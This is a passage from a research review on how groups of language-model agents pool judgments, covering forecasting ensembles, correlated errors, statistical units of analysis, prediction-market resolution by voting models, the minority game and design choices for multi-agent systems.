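Models may correctly predict how people behave in an experiment and still behave differently as participants. In *Bias Cascade*, Zheng and colleagues found this gap in all eight models they tested. GPT-6 Luna, for example, scored 0.647 out of 1 for predicting the direction of human effects and 0.260 when its copies acted as the participants. Telling GLM-5.3's agents what the model had predicted raised their score only from 0.453 to 0.520, a difference that could be due to chance.

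Zheng and colleagues argue that small differences in behaviour compound when agents interact. In their example, two players each choose 0 or 1 at random and then choose again. The first player always repeats their choice. The second player sees that choice and either copies it, so the two always match in the second round, or does the opposite, so they never match. Either way, each player chooses 1 half of the time, so a researcher who checked only those frequencies would see no difference.

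The results fit this account. Models did worse on tasks where an effect had to pass through more steps of interaction, but only in runs where the model had predicted the effect correctly. The researchers judged the number of steps by hand, and the tasks differ in many other ways. The gap between prediction and simulation scores was large for tasks on networks, communication and collective intelligence, which averaged 0.596 and 0.011. In social psychology the averages were nearly equal, at 0.521 and 0.508.

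A group of models that fails to reproduce a human effect may still pool information well, especially if the effect comes from a human bias. A model's ability to describe herding or a hidden profile is poor evidence of how copies of it will behave in a group. Galanis's traders, for example, could describe the dirty-faces puzzle but did not identify their own game as an example of it.

### Counting models instead of runs

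Thousands of runs can make a result look more general than it is. Suppose four models play a herding game 1,000 times each and herd in 10%, 30%, 50% and 70% of their runs. The average is 40%. If all 4,000 runs were independent, the standard error would be

√(0.4 × 0.6 / 4,000) = 0.8 percentage points

and the 95% confidence interval would run from about 38.5% to 41.5%. Yet none of the four models falls within that range, and there is no reason to expect a fifth to do so. Treating each model as one observation gives a standard error of

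25.8 / √4 = 12.9 percentage points

where 25.8 is the standard deviation of the four rates. With so few observations, the interval runs from about 0% to 81%. A million more runs of the same four models would hardly narrow it.

Statisticians express this loss of information as a design effect. As *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, explains, it equals

1 + *ρ*(*n* − 1)

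where *n* is the number of runs per model and *ρ* is the correlation between runs of the same model. In the example, *ρ* is about 0.26 and the design effect is about 261, so the 4,000 runs reveal as much about models in general as 15 independent runs would. The effective number of votes in a panel of judges comes from the same formula.

The differences between real models can be even larger. In Bin Tareaf's prisoner's dilemma, average cooperation ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the model, and most models varied little from run to run. Hashemi and colleagues had 168,480 agents choose songs, but the agents ran on only 13 models. *GYROval* reports that standard corrections for clustering work poorly with fewer than about 50 clusters. With 11 to 20 models as the clusters, a test designed to give false positives 5% of the time gives them 8% to 12% of the time.

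The right unit of analysis depends on the question. Repeated runs can show how GPT-4o responds to one particular prompt. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) accepts that such answers may be independent draws from that model, but points out that they are not independent in the way answers from different people are. Even a thousand runs of one wording provide little evidence about other wordings. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends planning the size of a study around independent units, such as distinct prompts, rather than the number of responses.

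Twenty agents trading in one market produce one price history, so the market counts as one observation. *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* (Zheng, Luo and Luu, 2026) tested how much interaction changes copies of a model. Eight copies of a Qwen3 model received private briefs and spent 30 rounds discussing how to divide a budget. They completed an unrelated personality questionnaire before and after the discussion. Their answers shifted by 0.18 points more per trait on the rating scale than those of copies that had the same briefs but no discussion.

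About three-quarters of that extra shift also appeared when agents wrote at similar length without a partner, so most of it may not come from interaction. The measure counts movement in any direction, so it does not show that agents in a group became more alike. A simpler reason to count each group as one observation is that its members respond to one another, so an early remark can affect all of them.

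### What differed between people and models

Comparisons with people are often less direct than the matching names of the tasks suggest.

| | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Stakes | Cash that depended on their results, in most of the markets and games | A goal or promised payment in the prompt |
| Stimuli | Recordings of songs | Song lyrics |
| Instructions in the queue | Their own condition | Both conditions, in the runs that matched people |
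| Learning in the queue | 26 rounds | One decision per agent in Kong and colleagues' version |
| Discussion of hidden profiles | Free chat for up to 15 minutes | One or two sentences per turn |

Learning over rounds may matter most in markets and discussions. Bin Tareaf had groups of four decide how much to contribute to a common fund over ten rounds. People typically contribute about half of their points at first and then gradually less. Eight of 11 models were close to the human figure in the first round, but none was close by the last, and only one reduced its contributions as people do. Matching people's first decisions is therefore weak evidence that a group of models will behave like a human group in later rounds.

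The human results are uncertain as well. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) found that few of the studies it reviewed considered noise or bias in their human benchmark data. The three human estimates range from 0.22 to 0.85 for the effect of informed buyers on the response to a longer wait. Saxena and colleagues compared their models with only six human markets, and Li and colleagues with 24 discussion groups.

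*Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (2026) raises a more basic objection, that a persona in a prompt is not equivalent to a human subject. This objection matters much less for research on the models themselves.

The most secure findings don't depend on a comparison with humans. Li and colleagues' agents chose correctly far more often when they had all the facts than after a discussion, and Kohli's nine judges made many of the same mistakes as one another. Comparisons that keep the model the same and change one thing, such as turning Qwen3-14B's reasoning on or off in the forecasting market, are also fairly secure. These results may still depend on the prompt, as the hidden-profile scores did.

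Claims about how much models herd compared with people are weaker, because the song study used different materials and procedures for people and models, and because the trading results changed when Hansen and Lee ran more sessions.

### The age of the models

The strongest public models in December 2026 are Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4. No published study appears to have tested any of them in these experiments.

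| Experiment | Among the newest models tested | Year of release |
|---|---|---|
| Asset market with trading | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o | 2024 |
| Private clue and scripted advisers | Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini | 2025 |
| Trading in sequence | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 |
| Buyers in a queue | GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 | 2025 |
| Hidden profiles (HiddenBench) | Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 Nano | 2025 |
| Panel of nine judges | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2025 |
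| Song recommendations | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2026 |
| Prediction market | GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 |

Zheng and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-6 Luna in *Bias Cascade*. These models are closer to the current ones, but their scores do not measure how well groups pool information.

The few reruns on newer models show no simple trend. Galanis's April teams did better in the easier markets but not in the hardest one. In the queue experiment, GPT-5 needed less help than GPT-4o but still failed with the original instructions. The evidence on contamination is also dated, because Bose and Bin Tareaf tested only open models, most of them small.

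Calculation mistakes are the most likely to have disappeared. Shared errors could be more persistent, because Ross and colleagues found that more capable models traded more similarly.

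## What happens in working systems that pool agents' judgments

Forecasting is a convenient test of pooling outside the laboratory, because events eventually settle every question. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) asked 15 models for the probability that statements from Manifold, a prediction market where people bet play money, were true. The models ranged from Mistral 7B, run on a local computer, to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. They could not search the internet or see one another's answers.

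### Equal and learned weights

Douven used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 for a true statement, 0 for a false one). Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. The table covers the 94 questions whose answers became known after the training data of all 15 models ended.

| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression (learned weights) | 0.241 |
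| Always answering 50% | 0.250 |
| Neural network (learned weights) | 0.264 |
| Mean of the 15 forecasts | 0.313 |
| Median of the 15 forecasts | 0.343 |

Averaging the models' estimates scored worse than answering 50% every time. The two learned methods set their weights from 160 earlier questions with known answers, and both beat the mean. Much of that gain may come from caution, since answering 50% every time would achieve most of it. But the learned methods also separated true statements from false ones better than chance. Given one of each, they rated the true one as more likely 63% and 66% of the time, compared with 50% for the mean.

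A formula with only two models scored 0.243, almost as good as logistic regression. If *a* is Gemini Pro's forecast and *b* is Claude Haiku 4.5's, the combined forecast is

1 / (1 + e^(*b* − *a*))

If both models give 80%, the formula returns 50%. If Gemini Pro gives 80% and Haiku gives 50%, it returns 57%. Its output always stays between 27% and 73%, so its forecasts are always cautious. Its score may overstate its accuracy, because Douven's search for the formula used about half of the 94 questions.

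### Why a weak model can help

Suppose two forecasters make errors that average out to zero, and the weaker one's errors are typically twice as large. If *r* is the correlation between their errors, the best weight for the weaker forecaster is

(1 − 2*r*) / (5 − 4*r*)

and the stronger one gets the rest. When the errors are independent, the weaker forecaster gets a weight of 20%, and the combination has a fifth less error variance than the stronger forecaster alone. At *r* = 0.5 the weaker forecaster is useless and gets no weight. At *r* = 0.8 its weight is −33%, and the combination is again a fifth better. The weaker forecaster is then useful as a measure of the error that both share, which the negative weight subtracts.

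Nine of the 15 models got negative weights in Douven's logistic regression. The size of a model's weight had a correlation of 0.48 with how independent its errors were and almost none with its accuracy. Douven concludes that the method exploits differences between the models' errors instead of picking the best models. With only 15 models, though, a correlation of 0.48 could be due to chance. Some weights may be negative simply because all five small models tended to rate false statements above true ones in the main set of 208 questions, so it made sense to count their forecasts in reverse.

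Weights learned from old questions may favor models that remember the answers. Models were up to 26 percentage points more accurate on questions resolved before their training data ended than on later ones. With old questions included, the average of the small models had a Brier score 36% worse than the average of the large ones, but on the 94 newer questions it was only 9% worse.

Manifold's human traders did much better than the models. By September 2024, only 27 of the 208 questions had an answer, and the market prices at that date scored 0.204 (lower is better). The four models with training data ending at that time scored between 0.328 and 0.389. Unlike the models, the traders could also react to one another's bets.

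### The median of three guesses

Talebirad, Parsaee and colleagues (2026), in *Wisdom of the Machines*, tested estimates of quantities instead of probabilities. They asked GPT-4o-mini, Qwen2-VL-72B and Llama 3.2 11B to estimate people's weights, the weights of small objects and the prices of Amazon products from pictures, with 100 items of each kind. The median of the three models' answers beat 68% of individual guesses on average, compared with 65% in an earlier study of human crowds.

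Some of this success is guaranteed, because the middle of three guesses can never be the worst. Beating other guesses also doesn't make an estimate accurate. When the models saw only a picture of a product, the median of their price guesses was off by 88% on average. Adding the product's title reduced the average error to 45%.

Using different models helped more than asking one model repeatedly. For one person in the study, the estimates from Qwen and GPT-4o-mini were too low and Llama's were too high, so the median was closer than any single model's estimate. Talebirad and colleagues sampled each model 75 times per picture at five temperatures, but this brought no significant improvement. Repeated samples from a model that underestimates will mostly be too low as well.

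The median was more accurate than the mean here but less accurate in Douven's forecasts. A guess about a price can be wrong by any amount, so one wild guess can badly distort the mean. Probabilities must fall between 0 and 100%, so outliers do less damage, and averaging helps by pulling overconfident forecasts towards 50%. Suppose three models give probabilities of 90%, 90% and 20%, so that the median is 90% and the mean is 67%. If such statements are true half of the time, the median's Brier score is 0.41 and the mean's is 0.28 (lower is better).

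### Deciding how prediction markets pay out

Before a prediction market can pay its traders, someone has to decide whether the event happened. In *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, Kota (2026) had three models decide this for 1,189 questions from the exchange Kalshi. The models were DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.3 70B and an OpenAI model, which Kota calls GPT-5 nano in the text and GPT-4o in the results. All three read the same search results for each question, then answered Yes or No and stated their confidence.

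| Method | Correct |
|---|---|
| Single models | 81.2–82.4% |
| Majority vote | 82.9% |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 83.4% |
| Discussion, then vote | 76.1% |

The weighted vote got only 12 more questions right than the best single model. If the models had erred independently, a majority vote would have been right about 91% of the time. But their errors had correlations of 0.53 to 0.69, so their votes were equivalent to about 1.4 independent votes. The problem Kohli found among nine judges also appears when models apply real contracts to real evidence.

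In the discussion, each model answered alone, read the other two models' answers and reasons, and answered again. The models changed only 88 of 3,567 answers, 45 from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right. This net loss of two answers doesn't support Kota's explanation that accuracy was lower because confident models talked others out of correct answers.

The agents in the version with discussion were less accurate even before they saw one another's answers. When all three agreed in the first round, they were right 80% of the time, compared with 88% for unanimous answers in the version without discussion. Kota describes the first round as identical to that version, so the cause of the difference is unclear. The discussion itself seems to have changed little, but it added to the cost.

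Agreement and confidence were more useful for deciding which questions to pass to people. For the version without discussion, the table splits the questions at the median confidence of 0.91.

| | Higher confidence | Lower confidence |
|---|---|---|
| All three models agree | 97.9% correct (563 questions) | 75.4% correct (415 questions) |
| Two against one | 56.5% correct (46 questions) | 58.2% correct (165 questions) |

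Kota proposes settling a question automatically only if all three models agree with high confidence. This covers 47% of the 1,189 questions, with 12 errors, and leaves the rest to people. The real error rate could be higher, because Kota chose the confidence threshold using the same questions. Many of the questions were also related, since they came from only 703 markets.

Agreement alone would be a poor rule, because the models were unanimous in 114 of the majority vote's 203 errors. One question was whether the S&P 500 share index would rise above a certain level by the start of 2026. It did, but the search had returned only old forecasts, and all three models answered No because they found no report of the rise. More models reading the same results would probably have made the same mistake. Kota suggests letting models answer that the evidence is insufficient, which might have sent this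 question to a person.

### When being different pays

Agents that compete for something scarce can do worse when they think alike. In the minority game, an odd number of players each choose side A or B at the same time, and those on the smaller side win. Drivers choosing between two roads face a similar problem, since the better road is the one that fewer people take.

Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026), in *Crowded at the Frontier*, ran the game with 11 agents, some using Gemini 3.1 Pro and the rest the weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Each agent saw the last three winning sides and its own recent choices. Winners gained a point and losers lost one. The table shows average points per round after 50 rounds of practice.

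| Pro agents out of 11 | Each Pro agent | Each Flash-Lite agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | −0.26 |
| 1 | −0.13 | −0.25 |
| 2 | −0.26 | −0.24 |
| 3 | −0.27 | −0.24 |
| 6 | −0.46 | −0.13 |
| 11 | −0.40 | – |

The averages are negative because most players lose in each round. If the players split as evenly as possible, the average would be −0.09, and if they all tossed coins, it would be about −0.25. The all-Flash-Lite group did about as well as it would have by tossing coins, and the all-Pro group did clearly worse.

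A single Pro agent can profit from noticing which side the others favour and choosing the opposite one. If six out of 11 agents do this, they become the majority and lose. Chong and colleagues work out when the advantage ends. Suppose each weak agent chooses the popular side with probability ½ + *ε*, and each strong agent avoids it with probability *q*. If strong agents make up a share *f* of the group, the two pulls balance when

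2*ε*(1 − *f*) = (2*q* − 1)*f*

which gives

*f* = 2*ε* / (2*ε* + 2*q* − 1)

With the experiment's estimates of *ε* = 0.039 and *q* = 0.737, the advantage ends when strong agents make up 14% of the group. If the strong model improved to *q* = 0.9, the advantage would end at 9%, so a model that is better at spotting the popular side gives an advantage to fewer of its users.

In the experiment the advantage ended at about 13%. This closely matches the theory but is weak evidence for it, because the experiment was a pilot with one to three runs per setting and the single Pro agent's lead was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The large loss with six Pro agents is more convincing, but it could have happened even if they hadn't read the crowd, since six agents that share any rule will often choose the same side and outnumber everyone else.

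Chong and colleagues also gave every agent a private random number that it could use to vary its choices, but few choices followed the number. With six Pro agents, the correlation between their choices fell from 0.25 to 0.09, yet they still did worse than the weaker agents. Larger groups may behave differently, since Flint and colleagues found that changing a group's size could change which option it settled on.

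### How better agents can make a worse group

The same reversal can happen when agents aren't competing to be on the smaller side. Ross and colleagues point out that more capable models may make smaller errors but share more of them. Their formula for the variance of a group's average shows when this is harmful. Suppose a weaker model's errors have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.2 between agents, while a stronger model's have a variance of 0.6 and a correlation of 0.5. In groups of more than five agents, the weaker model's average then has the lower variance.

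| Agents | Variance with the weaker model | Variance with the stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 100 | 0.21 | 0.30 |

A group of 100 agents does better with the weaker model, even though a single agent does better with the stronger one. Each user still has a reason to switch to the stronger model, because no single user controls how similar the agents are to one another.

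Ross and colleagues found that correlation rises with capability. But more capable models also make smaller errors, so a group of them does worse only if the rise in correlation more than offsets that improvement. The researchers' comparison of models does not establish this. It also used 21 pairs drawn from only seven models, so the pairs were not independent observations.

Ross and colleagues' market simulations are more encouraging, since adding models made prices more accurate unless all the models read the same misleading commentary. When the information was accurate, the average price error was 2.10 with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the three models tested, and 1.33 with Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. Ross and colleagues attribute this difference to Sonnet's smaller orders rather than to shared errors.

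Shared errors could matter in real markets too, because customers of the trading platform Robinhood can now use their own agents. On 27 May 2026, Robinhood (2026) announced that customers could connect agents that day to trade, at first only in shares, and to make credit card purchases. Bloomberg's *Robinhood Launches AI Stock Trading, Purchases on Credit Cards* (2026) reported the launch the same day. Each trading agent has a separate account and can trade only with the money its owner puts there. Robinhood notifies the owner of every trade, and the owner can disconnect the agent at any time.

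These safeguards limit what one customer can lose, but they do not stop thousands of agents from making the same trade after reading the same news. Robinhood also says that it does not supervise, monitor or audit the agents. There is no public evidence yet on how similarly the agents trade or whether they affect prices.

### Design choices and their support

Tests with models favour collecting each agent's judgment before showing it the others'. In *POIROT*, Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues (2026) asked the agents in a team to vote on which part of the system had caused a failure. The cases included a robot-assisted rehabilitation team and a trading system with 12 agents. In some versions the agents voted after writing their own assessments, and in others they first read everyone's assessments or questioned one another.

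Reading one another's assessments made agents agree on a culprit, often the wrong one. Questioning broke up the agreement but did not restore the lost accuracy. Agents that assessed the failure alone and then voted beat a single outside judge in all nine combinations of model and test. The version with sharing and questioning beat the judge in eight and cost more.

A designer could instead let agents see the others' answers and try to make them harder to sway. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), asking models to reason step by step cut conformity to a unanimous majority from 13.3% to 6.7%. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) reports that methods that help models keep a right answer often also make them reject correct advice when they are wrong. Reasoning helped models both keep right answers and accept correct advice, but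 only in subjects where they could reliably work out the answer themselves.

Hiding running counts from agents may make their pooled judgments more accurate, but this is an inference. The song experiment tested hiding counts with models, but it couldn't measure accuracy because the songs had no correct ranking. Hashemi and colleagues found large differences between groups even when the songs appeared in random order with their counts, so avoiding a ranked list is only a partial remedy.

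Hiding counts could matter most when a system chooses which items to examine. Hashemi and colleagues compare their agents, who could read only four songs, to search systems that pass a short list of documents to a model. If popularity decides which items make the list, a good item may never be read. A system could hide the counts during that first selection and show them later, but the experiment did not test this because agents saw them at both stages.

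In tests, the benefit of mixing different models varied greatly by task. It was clear in Talebirad and colleagues' visual estimates but came to only a few questions in Kota's votes. Li and Hai found with their committees that using models from different companies is not enough. To be worth using, a team should also do better than one strong agent with the same computing budget. *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026) made that comparison across 260 set-ups and found that a team's advantage can disappear as models improve.

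The evidence that weighting models by error correlation improves accuracy is mixed and partly indirect. Douven's learned weights improved forecasts, but the method fitted them to past answers and did not use the correlations directly. Kohli's weighting methods recovered little of the accuracy that the nine judges lost through shared errors. Weights cannot help when every model makes the same mistake, as in the S&P 500 question. Setting the weights also requires many questions with known answers, preferably questions newer than all the models' training data.

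**Keeping unshared evidence visible.** Laboratory tests with models strongly support having agents share evidence that the others lack. Li and colleagues' agents nearly always solved their hidden profiles once each agent's opening message contained everything it knew. But sharing reports reduced accuracy in the closest test in a more practical setting, by Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, where each agent had direct knowledge of its own part of the work.

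The difference may come from what the agents shared. The reports in the failure study named suspects as well as observations, and the combined document listed every component that more than one agent had flagged. Agents therefore received new evidence together with something close to a running count. Repeating the study with only the observations shared would test whether the count caused the harm.

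A designer might also label facts that only one agent knows, so that the others do not overlook them. The idea comes from research on human groups, which tend to neglect such facts, and no one appears to have tested it directly with models.
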